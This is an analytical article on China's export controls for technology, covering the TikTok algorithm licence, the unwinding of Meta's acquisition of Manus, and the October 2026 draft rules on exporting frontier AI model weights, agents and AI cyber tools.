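| Personalised recommendation | Named without detail | Kept, with examples |

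The examples, which first appeared in the December 2022 draft, include learning users' preferences from large amounts of data and matching content to those preferences. A company could now export an English voice assistant without a licence under these items, but ByteDance still needed one to export its recommendation technology.

### From a sale to a licence

The first American attempt to force a sale of TikTok failed, and President Biden revoked Trump's order in June 2021. When the US renewed its pressure, MOFCOM objected again. In March 2023, a spokeswoman said that a sale would involve exporting technology and would need a licence under Chinese law, according to CGTN's *MOFCOM* (2023).

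Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. The app went offline for several hours when the deadline arrived in January 2025, but Trump, back in office, postponed enforcement. In April, White House officials thought they were close to a deal to move TikTok into a new American-owned company. Fortune (2025) reports that China backed out after Trump announced new tariffs. MOFCOM repeated on 9 April that a sale of the American assets would need its approval for the export of technology, according to MLex's *TikTok asset sale needs China's tech export approval, Mofcom says* (2025).

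The two governments reached an outline agreement in Madrid that September. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said it included a licence to use the algorithm and other intellectual property. He added that the Chinese government would examine and approve the technology exports involved, according to CGTN (2025).

The TikTok deal closed in January 2026, giving American and other non-Chinese investors control of a new joint venture and leaving ByteDance with 19.9%. *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (Axios, 2026) reports that the venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and will retrain it on American users' data. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) describes how the companies divided the business.

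| Part of the business | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the algorithm | ByteDance |
| Retraining the algorithm for American users | Joint venture |
| American users' data | Joint venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Content moderation | Joint venture |
| Online shopping, advertising and marketing | TikTok's existing US companies, outside the venture |

Bloomberg reported that the venture might pay ByteDance up to half of its American profits for the technology.

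The licence leaves some doubt about who controls the algorithm. MERICS warned before the deal closed that the American side would get operational control but not ownership, and might have little say over updates that ByteDance designed in Beijing. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, asked how ByteDance would transfer the algorithm, whether the licence would include maintenance by engineers in China, and whether the venture could run the service well without them. It is unclear from public accounts of the deal whether ByteDance handed over a trained system or only the code for training a new one.

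### Did the listing give Beijing a veto?

The listing gave Beijing a legal basis for blocking a sale of the algorithm, and the history of the deal suggests that the listing mattered. American politicians had demanded a clean break from ByteDance, but the company still owns the algorithm. Because ByteDance kept it, China also did not have to approve an outright sale. Gordon calls that approval one of the thorniest issues in the talks.

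Beijing may have had less influence than this suggests, because ByteDance had its own reasons to keep the algorithm. The final structure resembles Project Texas, ByteDance's 2023 offer to Washington to store American data in the United States and let officials inspect its code. China could also have pressured ByteDance without a Catalogue entry. Although China could block the sale of the algorithm, it could not have stopped the United States from closing TikTok.

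There appears to be no public record of a formal application, refusal or licence. Semafor's *China, US sign off on TikTok US spinoff* (2026) reports that both governments approved the deal, citing people familiar with the matter. Asked about the deal the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that China's position had been consistent and clear, according to Fortune (2026). The best evidence that Beijing used its power for leverage is that it withdrew its support in April 2025 after a tariff announcement unrelated to the algorithm.

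### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its engineers developed an early version at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, and released the agent in March 2025. Chinese state media praised it as the country's next DeepSeek, referring to the AI developer whose cheap models had drawn worldwide attention.

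That spring Manus raised $75 million in a funding round led by the American investor Benchmark. In July it closed its Chinese offices and dismissed dozens of employees. It then moved its operations to Singapore without seeking Chinese approval, according to Reuters' sources in KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*. About 40 core technical staff moved, according to Nye and Sun (2026) in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy*.

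On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM said it would work with other departments to assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether moving Manus's staff and technology to Singapore had required an export licence. Cui Fan had already called on his blog for an investigation.

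Officials summoned two of the founders to Beijing in March. Five people told Reuters that the authorities then barred both men from leaving China. The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was unaware of the matter.

On 27 April, the office that reviews the security of foreign investments at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) carried the announcement, which gave no reasons. Meta said the transaction had complied fully with the law.

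### Why officials used investment law

The authorities issued the order under the foreign investment security review, according to an article by a Chinese disputes lawyer on the legal directory Chambers and Partners. In January they said they would also consider export control and technology trade laws, but they announced no finding on whether Manus had broken either.

The Catalogue did not clearly cover Manus. Its main AI items were recommendation systems and speech or interface technology specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and it had no entry for AI agents as such. Public information does not show whether any part of the Manus product fell under these items. If none did, the company needed no licence under the Catalogue.

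Export law also offered a weaker remedy because it did not let regulators reverse a change of ownership, as the law firm O'Melveny points out in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). By the time officials acted, Manus's staff were working in Meta's Singapore offices. A fine for an unlicensed export would have punished Manus but left Meta with the technology.

Under the investment rules, officials can prohibit a deal that affects national security and order the parties to restore the earlier position. The rules cover both direct and indirect foreign investment, and the fields they list include key technologies and important internet products. The Chambers article reconstructs the legal reasoning roughly as follows:

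- Engineers developed Manus in China, at a Chinese company in which the founder still held 28% in early 2025.
- The product, technology and team stayed largely the same when the business moved to Singapore.
- Meta's purchase of the Singapore company was therefore an indirect foreign investment in a Chinese project.

The official decision supports this account because it referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project", not of a company. But the office never published its reasoning, and Chinese law allows no appeal against such a decision.

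Kenneth Zhou, a partner at the Beijing law firm JunHe, thinks export controls did influence the outcome. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), he suggests that officials worried about the transfer of Manus's algorithms and system design, about its data linked to China, and about strengthening an American competitor. These motives are plausible, though Zhou infers them from the circumstances. Nye and Sun describe the investment review as a backstop that lets Beijing keep technology the Catalogue does not list.

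In the Manus case, Beijing seems to have worried less about protecting a Chinese lead in AI than about losing a promising team to an American competitor and other founders following the same route. Manus did not build its own model. Its agent ran on Western language models, so American companies already had the most expensive part of the system.

Undoing the deal took months. On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent of Meta again and would delete some of the data from the time Meta owned it. An order to undo a deal can't erase what Meta's engineers learned in the meantime, which gives Beijing a good reason to prefer approval before a transfer.

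Officials had also begun to restrict other ways of taking AI technology out of China. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad. Regulators were investigating whether other AI start-ups that had moved overseas had broken export control rules. According to Tan's Straits Times column *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026), the outbound investment rules of 1 July gave regulators broad powers to unwind completed deals.

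### The talks of June and July 2026

None of these measures stopped a Chinese company from publishing its model weights. Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), among others, published theirs, and anyone abroad could download the files without buying a company or hiring an engineer.

On 7 July, Reuters reported that MOFCOM had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The report relied on three people with knowledge of the talks (summarised in Quartz, 2026). The limits could have applied to both closed and open-weight models, including those not yet released. Officials had not made a decision or set a timetable. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says that the state planning agency was also involved.

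The Financial Times published a more detailed account on 21 July, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises.

| Subject | Reuters, 7 July | Financial Times, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Limit foreign access to the most advanced | Limit foreign downloads of the weights but keep online access |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Limit transfers abroad |
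| Chips | Not mentioned | Possibly bar foreign manufacturers from making advanced chips to Chinese designs |
| Ownership | Limit who may invest in AI companies | Tighten oversight of foreign acquisitions |
| Leaks and theft | Treat as national security offences | Not mentioned |
| Legal route | Unknown | Possibly the next revision of the Catalogue |

The chip proposal concerned Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance sending their designs to foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. This transfers know-how abroad, but a ban could have kept Chinese designers from using the factories they needed.

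Keeping online access would preserve much of the business of selling AI abroad, though foreign customers could no longer run or modify the most advanced models on their own computers. The October draft also distinguishes between using a model online and having a copy of it, much as China distinguishes between LFP powder and the recipes for it.

Some news reports linked the talks to a three-tier scheme, which was a proposal by legal scholars and not a government plan. The scholars met in May and published their conclusions in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Under their proposal, developers would only have to register ordinary open-source software, officials would review the security of more capable tools, and the most powerful models would stay inside China or remain unreleased. TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* attributes the scheme to the scholars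 and adds that Reuters could not learn how the ministry's own limits would work.

During the consultation, people in the industry warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for Chinese companies to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic. Free downloads had helped Chinese models spread because foreign developers could adapt the models and build products on them. Developers have less reason to start building on a Chinese model if they expect future versions to stay in China. In July, Gradient Flow was already advising readers to keep a backup supplier and avoid relying on a single family of models.

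The companies also had a commercial interest in opposing the controls, and the objectors are unnamed in public accounts. Their warning resembles the one Bai Chong'en gave in 2023 about the solar wafer controls.

### Xi's speech of 17 July

Between the two news reports, Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with a speech that seemed at odds with them. He urged countries to encourage open source, collaboration and sharing. According to Tan, he also said China would promote its open-source models, help other countries develop AI and train thousands of specialists in the developing world. Nearly 30 countries joined a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation at the conference, and the Chinese government released a plan to promote its open-source models overseas.

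Tan contrasts Xi's speech with officials' actions, including the reported talks, the Manus order and the new investment rules, and concludes that Beijing wants to spread Chinese AI widely while controlling its most valuable technology. The government could do both by encouraging companies to publish most models and restricting only the strongest. But Chinese developers had won their foreign users with their strongest open-weight models, so a low threshold for restrictions would undermine the policy Xi had just announced.

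### Washington's restrictions on its own models

In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic, on national security grounds. Mythos is particularly good at finding weaknesses in software. The government eased the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in mid-July only selected American organisations could use Mythos, according to Tan.

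Several sources connect these restrictions to the Chinese talks. Quartz reports that officials in Beijing feared that someone could use Mythos to attack Chinese systems. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called for China to build something comparable. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (Trivium China, 2026) says that China had seen Washington control access to dangerous models and "wants a similar function". *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) describes the talks as part of a long series of trade restrictions by both countries.

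These are mostly the judgements of journalists and analysts, and none of them cites a Chinese official who gives the American restrictions as the reason. The dates are also inconclusive. The talks and the American restrictions both began around June, but the legal scholars had met in May and the Manus order came in April, so China was already trying to keep AI technology at home before the United States acted. The American decision may still have made officials move faster or given them a model to copy.

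Fear of Mythos alone would not explain the Chinese proposals, because stopping foreigners from downloading a Chinese model does not protect Chinese computers from an American one. It could stop foreign attackers from using a Chinese model with similar abilities, and it could keep competitors from studying or adapting the technology. The American restrictions limited who could use Anthropic's models through the company's service, since Anthropic does not publish its weights. The Chinese proposals, according to the Financial Times, would have left that kind of access open.

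## What would the October 2026 draft do to frontier model weights?

The draft of 16 October 2026 would require a licence to export the weights of the largest and highest-ranked Chinese AI models. Foreigners could still use those models online without a licence, and developers who publish their weights for anyone to download would get one automatically. The controls would therefore most affect private deals, in which a Chinese company sells a model, installs it on a foreign customer's servers or passes into foreign ownership. Their effect on open-weight releases depends on whether officials can refuse an automatic licence, which MOFCOM has not said.

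### The proposal and the rule already in force

The draft is part of Announcement No. 48, which MOFCOM issued with the science ministry and explained in a question-and-answer statement the same day. It would add 14 bans and 26 licence requirements to the Catalogue. According to MOFCOM's (商务部) Chinese text, the 23 AI technologies cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. An annex gives the entries and thresholds. The other 17 technologies concern solar power and biomedicine.

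The public had until 15 November to comment on the list, the thresholds and the exceptions. No final text appears to have come out by early December. The website Token Runner, in *Beijing's Turn* (2026), found neither an amended draft nor a final Catalogue on MOFCOM's pages on 28 October, while comments were still open. A final version within three weeks of the deadline would have been unusually fast. The battery draft of January 2025 took effect after more than six months, and the draft of December 2022 after almost a year.

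The same announcement created a registration duty, which already binds companies.

| | Proposed Catalogue entries | Pre-export registration |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft | In force since 16 October |
| What a company must do | Obtain a licence, or not export at all | File details of the export with MOFCOM |
| Which exports count | Transfers of the technology out of China, apart from the exceptions | Sale of ownership; licensing for use abroad; a change to a foreign owner or controller; other cases that MOFCOM names |
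| How long it lasts | Until the ministries amend the Catalogue | Until the revised Catalogue takes effect |

Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then report the exporter, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also count, so a company that licensed a model in September and planned to deliver the weights in November had to register. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence. The announcement contains no grounds for refusing a registration, but it sets no deadline for processing one and no penalty for failing to register.

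The rule on foreign ownership closely fits the Manus case. The journalist Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the case as an important reason for the new AI controls. If the rule had existed in 2025, Manus would probably have had to register when its technology passed to a Singapore company, provided its agent met the thresholds in the annex.

### Three tests for a restricted model

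The entry that matters most for frontier models is 266504X. According to Token Runner, a model falls into this restricted class if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros)
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability has reached a "globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

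Rong describes the entry as covering the core technology of such models. In practice this must include the weights, because MOFCOM treats installing a restricted model on servers abroad as a technology export, and nobody can install a model without its weights.

The first two thresholds are fixed, but the third depends on how a model ranks against its competitors. A Chinese model that ranks eighth in March may rank fifteenth by September, and its owner could then export it without a licence if the model is small enough. A relative threshold could keep the rule from becoming obsolete, as the Catalogue's entry on supercomputers did.

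The ranking test also comes closer than the older entries examined so far to making China's global position a written condition for control. But it doesn't require China to lead. A model can rank ninth behind models from several American companies, so the draft would restrict technology in which China is only near the front.

It is also the vaguest of the three. The note, as Token Runner reports it, doesn't specify which evaluations count, and a model may rank first in programming but twentieth in general knowledge. It is unclear whether several versions of one model would each take a place in the top ten.

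Timing creates another gap, because a new model has no public ranking until outsiders have tested it. The Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to People's Daily's *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026). Testers therefore had ten days to rank the model before its weights were released. A developer that published its weights on launch day could argue that its model had no ranking at the time of export, though officials might cite the developer's own test scores in response.

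### How much training reaches 10²⁶ operations?

Engineers estimate the computing work in a training run with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token in training, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Many large models consist of specialised blocks, only a few of which process each token, so the active parameters can be a small fraction of the total.

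Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active. Training it takes 6 × 50 billion, or 3 × 10¹¹, operations per token, so reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 330 trillion tokens. Training on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 12% of the threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would need more than 400 billion active parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations. A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach that total after about 8 trillion tokens. The compute test therefore matters mainly for models with many active parameters. For models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time, the size and ranking tests will usually apply first.

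The formula leaves out the further training that many models go through after learning from text, in which they attempt tasks repeatedly and learn from the results. If the ministries also count the operations used in that training, a model could reach the threshold with fewer tokens than the example suggests. Compute is also harder to check than size. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but officials would have to rely on the developer's records to find out how much compute the training used.

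### Which Chinese models meet the tests?

The ministries have not named any models, but journalists have compared the thresholds with published figures. Chan says Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters. Rong adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and considers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is smaller but ranks in the world's top ten. *从DeepSeek到K3* (Guancha 观察者网, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at nearly 3 trillion parameters and reports that it came first on a leaderboard for front-end web programming in July, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

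| Model | Size test | Ranking test | Weights | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Met: nearly 3 trillion | Probably met in July: first on one coding leaderboard | Public since 27 July | Outside the controls because already published |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Met: over 2 trillion | Not needed | Open version public | Open version outside the controls |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Met: over 2 trillion | Not needed | Closed | Licence needed to export the weights |
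| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not met: 1.6 trillion | Met, according to Rong | Public | Outside the controls because already published |

The compute test would not change any of these results, because each model already meets one of the other two tests, and meeting one is enough. Kimi K3's size alone would put it in the restricted class, whatever its ranking.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows that a developer can't escape the controls just by building a somewhat smaller model if that model still ranks near the top. It is 20% below the size threshold, but the ranking test would have restricted it if DeepSeek had not already published the complete weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

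ERNIE 5.0 is the only one of the four models that the draft would clearly restrict. Baidu could sell foreigners online access, but would need a licence to install the model on a foreign bank's own servers.

It is unclear whether the exemption for published technology covers later versions of a published model. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further, the new weights would differ from the ones people have already downloaded. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's statement specifies how much a model can change before it counts as new technology.

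### Training data, agents and hacking tools

The draft would also restrict some models because of their training data. Entry 266501J would ban the export of large models that are trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. Chinese law defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's lives or major public interests. A companion rule would require a licence for models trained on "important data", a broader and less sensitive category.

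Neither rule has a size threshold. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that such models would face export limits whatever their size. If officials regarded a hospital group's patient records as important data, its small diagnostic model could therefore need a licence while a much larger general chatbot did not.

Permission to offer online access may be less certain for prohibited models. MOFCOM says companies can offer restricted models abroad through an API, but it gives no such assurance for prohibited ones. A developer with core data in its training set could not safely assume that it may sell foreigners access from a server in China.

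Agents have their own entry, 266505X. Rong lists three sets of figures, any one of which would be enough for a licence requirement:

- Planning: the agent can split a task into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and a success rate of at least 90% on the steps.
- Cooperation: at least 60 agents can work together at the same time, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and reach at least 85% consistency.
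- Tools: the agent can use at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one at least 90% of the time and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

Another set of conditions covers fast decision-making, and a system must meet all of them. It must plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least ten agents, make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds while controlling ten or more units, and beat 90% of people on standard game benchmarks. Rong regards this as mainly a military category, but says game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase have beaten 99% of top human professionals. The technology behind those systems could therefore need a licence, even though the games themselves would not.

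The draft would ban the export of high-performing agents designed specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work, and would require a licence for other high-performing agents. An agent consists largely of software that directs a model, so a company might be free to export the model but need a licence for the software. According to Rong, the agent systems of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are the most likely to need licences.

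According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft's cyber entries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The ministries may have chosen the milder control for vulnerability research because defenders need to find weaknesses before they can repair them.

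These entries could affect frontier weights more than their titles suggest, because a strong general model can often do both jobs without any special tool. If officials treated such a model as malicious-code technology, its developer could not publish it at all, since an automatic licence is available only for restricted technology. A narrower interpretation would cover only purpose-built hacking systems and leave general models subject to the three tests. The narrower interpretation is more consistent with MOFCOM's promise that most AI technology will remain free to export, but MOFCOM has not ruled out the broader one.

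### What companies could do without an ordinary licence

China's Ministry of Commerce counts an activity as a technology export if it moves restricted technology from inside China to outside it. The table applies this test to a company that owns a restricted model.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
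| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Exports weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the model or licenses it to one foreign company | Ordinary licence |

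AsiaOne notes that leaving online access outside the controls could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more control over the transfer of sensitive technology. But a foreign bank or ministry that refuses to send its data to a Chinese company's servers would need its own copy of the model.

The exception for users' devices is hard to reconcile with the ministry's test, because a model that runs on a phone has its weights on the phone. The ministry probably considers lightweight versions too weak to matter. But it has not defined "lightweight", and the best small models keep improving.

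A company that runs a restricted model on its own foreign servers moves the weights out of China. The ministry described the risk in such cases as relatively controllable, presumably because the company keeps the only copies. It said only that such deployments "can" receive an automatic licence, and it didn't explain how a company would prove that it controls the servers. Renting space in an American company's data centre might not qualify.

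The interim rule also has a gap in this case. A company that copies its weights to its own servers in Singapore is not selling the model or changing its owner. If no separate subsidiary receives a licence to use the model, the transfer may not fall under any of the listed reasons to register.

Automatic licences would also cover building and running a Chinese company's own computing centre abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and having foreign factories make chips to Chinese designs. The last provision suggests that officials decided against the bar on foreign chip manufacturing that the Financial Times had reported in July. Sales of computing centres would be treated differently. According to Rong, a Chinese company would need a licence to export a complete system of 10,000 or more AI chips, including its hardware and software plans, to the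 Middle East or Southeast Asia.

### Does a new open-weight release need permission?

The exemption for technology "already" in the public domain covers open weights that a developer has published, but not publishing new ones. Caixin (财新网, 2026) likewise reports in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* that models that are already open fall outside the rules, while future open-source releases can receive an automatic licence.

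MOFCOM's wording supports treating the publication of weights as an export. It includes the open-sourcing of AI technology in a list of "technology exports" that qualify for automatic licences, and a developer would not need a licence if publishing weights were not an export. Under the draft, a new release would therefore need permission if the model met one of the three tests or contained important data. Developers could still publish smaller and lower-ranked models without permission.

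The draft would be broader than the US rule on AI exports of January 2025, which Washington later withdrew. The US rule controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to a Chinese translation hosted by China's Ministry of Commerce. A Chinese company would need an export licence to publish its weights under the draft, though officials are supposed to grant it immediately, whereas an American company did not need one under the US rule.

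It is less certain whether officials could refuse a licence. With goods, they must grant an automatic licence to anyone who applies in time. If the same principle applied to AI, the licence requirement would amount to advance notice. MOFCOM's phrase for the process, *ji bao ji chu* (roughly, "report and export at once"), suggests that it would.

But the existing technology rules don't provide for an automatic licence. The ordinary review for restricted technology assumes a foreign partner and a signed contract, and an open-weight release has neither. The ministries will have to write a new procedure, and until they do, the rule for goods is only an analogy.

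MOFCOM's wording leaves officials some discretion. MOFCOM promised that the process would "basically" be immediate and offered "automatic licences and other facilitation measures", but it did not state that every applicant would qualify. Officials could also withhold the easier treatment without formally refusing it, for example by deciding that a model contains core data, which would move it to the prohibited class, or that a release with limits on commercial use is not really open source. MOFCOM could also use its power to restrict a technology temporarily.

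Regularly refusing open releases would contradict the ministry's public promise, so refusals would probably be rare at first. Even if officials granted every licence, licensing would give them notice before the weights became public and time to talk privately with the developer, as they did with solar manufacturers in early 2026.

Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at Beijing Dacheng Law Offices who took part in the drafting, seem to share the uncertainty about procedure. They told Yuyuan Tantian that their main concern now was whether clearer operating instructions would follow.

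### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the duty began, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had completed their registrations. According to Token Runner, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

Several English reports described this as approval, including Stan's (2026) *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. A repost of that article, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), translates the original post as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese wording is weaker. It says that the companies had gone through the registration formalities and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing.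 It does not mention officials granting a right, which fits the announcement, since registration does not require approval.

People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before registration, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so registration did not give these companies their first access to foreign markets.

The evidence for MiniMax is stronger than for DeepSeek because it comes from the company's own statement to investors. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment. Neither Yuyuan Tantian's post nor MiniMax's statement, as Token Runner reports it, identifies the models, so outsiders can't tell which of the three tests they met. The companies may also have registered models that were only close to a threshold, since they had to judge for themselves whether a model met it and registering was safer.

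The registrations help settle whether the interim rule requires companies to register open-source releases. The announcement doesn't list such releases among the exports that companies must register. But publishing weights under an open licence lets people abroad use the technology, so it arguably counts as licensing for foreign use. MiniMax evidently took that view. The registration form suits open-source releases badly because it has fields for a recipient and an expected price, and a free download has no single recipient and no price.

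Two registrations within a week also suggest that the process was quick, at least for well-known companies whose success Beijing had reason to publicise. But the registrations are weak evidence of how an automatic licence would work, because officials were only collecting information.

### The official reasons

MOFCOM gave two main reasons for the AI controls, safety and openness. It warned that technology for writing malicious code could help attackers break into critical infrastructure, defence systems and core government networks, and could endanger humanity if it reached non-state groups. The ministry said the controls would help keep AI under human control. It wanted to support openness through the exceptions for open source and research. It also noted that all the major economies had introduced controls of some kind.

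The ministry wanted to use the registration duty to find out how much demand there was for exporting the listed technologies and to guard against possible risks in the meantime. The registrations could therefore help officials set the final thresholds.

The safety argument explains the cyber entries well but is less convincing for the models. A model that can help attackers becomes more dangerous when anyone can download it, yet a public release would get an automatic licence while a sale to one identifiable foreign company would need a full review. Yuyuan Tantian offers a partial answer, arguing that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, and that open weights let researchers everywhere run those tests and build safety tools. This is a reasonable argument for openness in general, but it doesn't explain how publishing a dangerous model would keep it away from criminals.

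Protecting a lead doesn't fully explain the exception either, because an open release also gives foreign competitors the weights. The draft makes more sense as a way to stop particular companies from acquiring Chinese technology privately. A sale like that of Manus gives one foreign buyer the technology, the company and often the engineers, and China loses a competitor. An open release attracts foreign users while the developer stays Chinese-owned. Yuyuan Tantian gives a similar explanation, describing the system as a way to identify and stop transfers disguised as ordinary business cooperation.

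There is little sign that the draft was a direct response to an American measure. Yuyuan Tantian dates the start of the drafting to the first half of 2026, and the proposal appeared while US-China relations were improving. The two governments had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, according to AsiaOne. However, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the draft could be seen as a broader response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements on AI, robotics and telecoms.

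MOFCOM says the revision doesn't target any country, which is accurate for the thresholds, since they are the same for every destination. But the ministry also promised more support for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy is among the founding signatories. The promise would give a China-led group of countries easier access to the technology than the United States or Europe would have, even though Yuyuan Tantian criticises Washington for dividing the world into camps on AI.

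## How do model weights differ from factory know-how?

Model weights are far easier to copy than factory know-how, they lose their value sooner, and foreign buyers have closer substitutes for them. A control on weights is therefore useless once the weights are public, and it gains China less than a control on an industrial process. But as with the older controls, a Chinese company can sell the use of a model without exporting its weights, much as it can sell magnets without exporting the process for making them.

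### Product, machine or recipe?

Model weights are a finished product, like a magnet, but their owner can also use them like the machine that makes magnets, to produce any number of answers. They don't contain the recipe for training the next model. A developer needs data, code and experienced staff for that, and open releases usually leave out at least the data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

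A foreign company that downloads Kimi K3 can run and adapt it immediately but doesn't learn how Moonshot made it. If the company instead acquires a rare-earth separation process, it must build a plant before it can use the process, but it then knows how to make the product and can improve the method. Publishing weights therefore reduces a country's ability to stay ahead less than teaching a process does, which weakens the case for restricting weights.

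### Copying and recall

A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in about 27 minutes. Tunguz, a technology investor, puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion. Transferring them over the same line would take about 37 and 32 minutes. Storing two bytes per parameter would double these times. Even a home connection of 100 megabits a second could transfer the 2-terabyte model in under two days.

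A model's skill is all in its weights file, so copying the file transfers it, whereas a separation plant needs equipment, years of adjustment and experienced operators. The recipient of a model still needs computers, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). But a company can rent that hardware from a cloud provider.

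Model weights are easy to copy, so secret transfers are hard to stop. Customs officers can hold a shipment of cathode powder, but a file doesn't go through customs, and one employee with access could send it abroad. Open releases are easier to control because they are public and only a few companies train models of this size. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop those companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means.

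Nobody can recall model weights after publication. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. Those copies would still work if Alibaba deleted its original files. Industrial controls can keep some force after a transfer because a foreign plant, unlike a downloaded model, needs spare parts and repairs. The suspended rules of October 2025 would have required licences for those parts and repairs.

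A control on weights therefore works only before release. This gives officials a reason to be stricter with a new model than with a new manufacturing process, since they can't correct the mistake of letting a model out. If researchers discover that a published model is good at breaking into computers, Beijing can restrict only its successors.

That danger has no real counterpart in the older cases. An attacker could use a Chinese model against Chinese networks, whereas a foreign magnet plant threatens only Chinese sales. Webster, writing two months before the draft, thought that cyber risks could eventually push Beijing towards control but evidently had not yet done so. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. On that evidence,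 open Chinese models are not yet the most capable tools for attackers, but their publishers, unlike the owners of closed models, can't cut off a user who misuses them.

### Selling the use and keeping the weights

The draft's exception for API access would let companies earn money abroad without exporting weights. The table compares what different foreign customers could do if their Chinese supplier stopped serving them.

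| What the customer has | After supplies stop | Finding another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | Existing ones keep working and stocks help for a while, but new motors need new magnets | Hard if the magnets need heavy rare earths |
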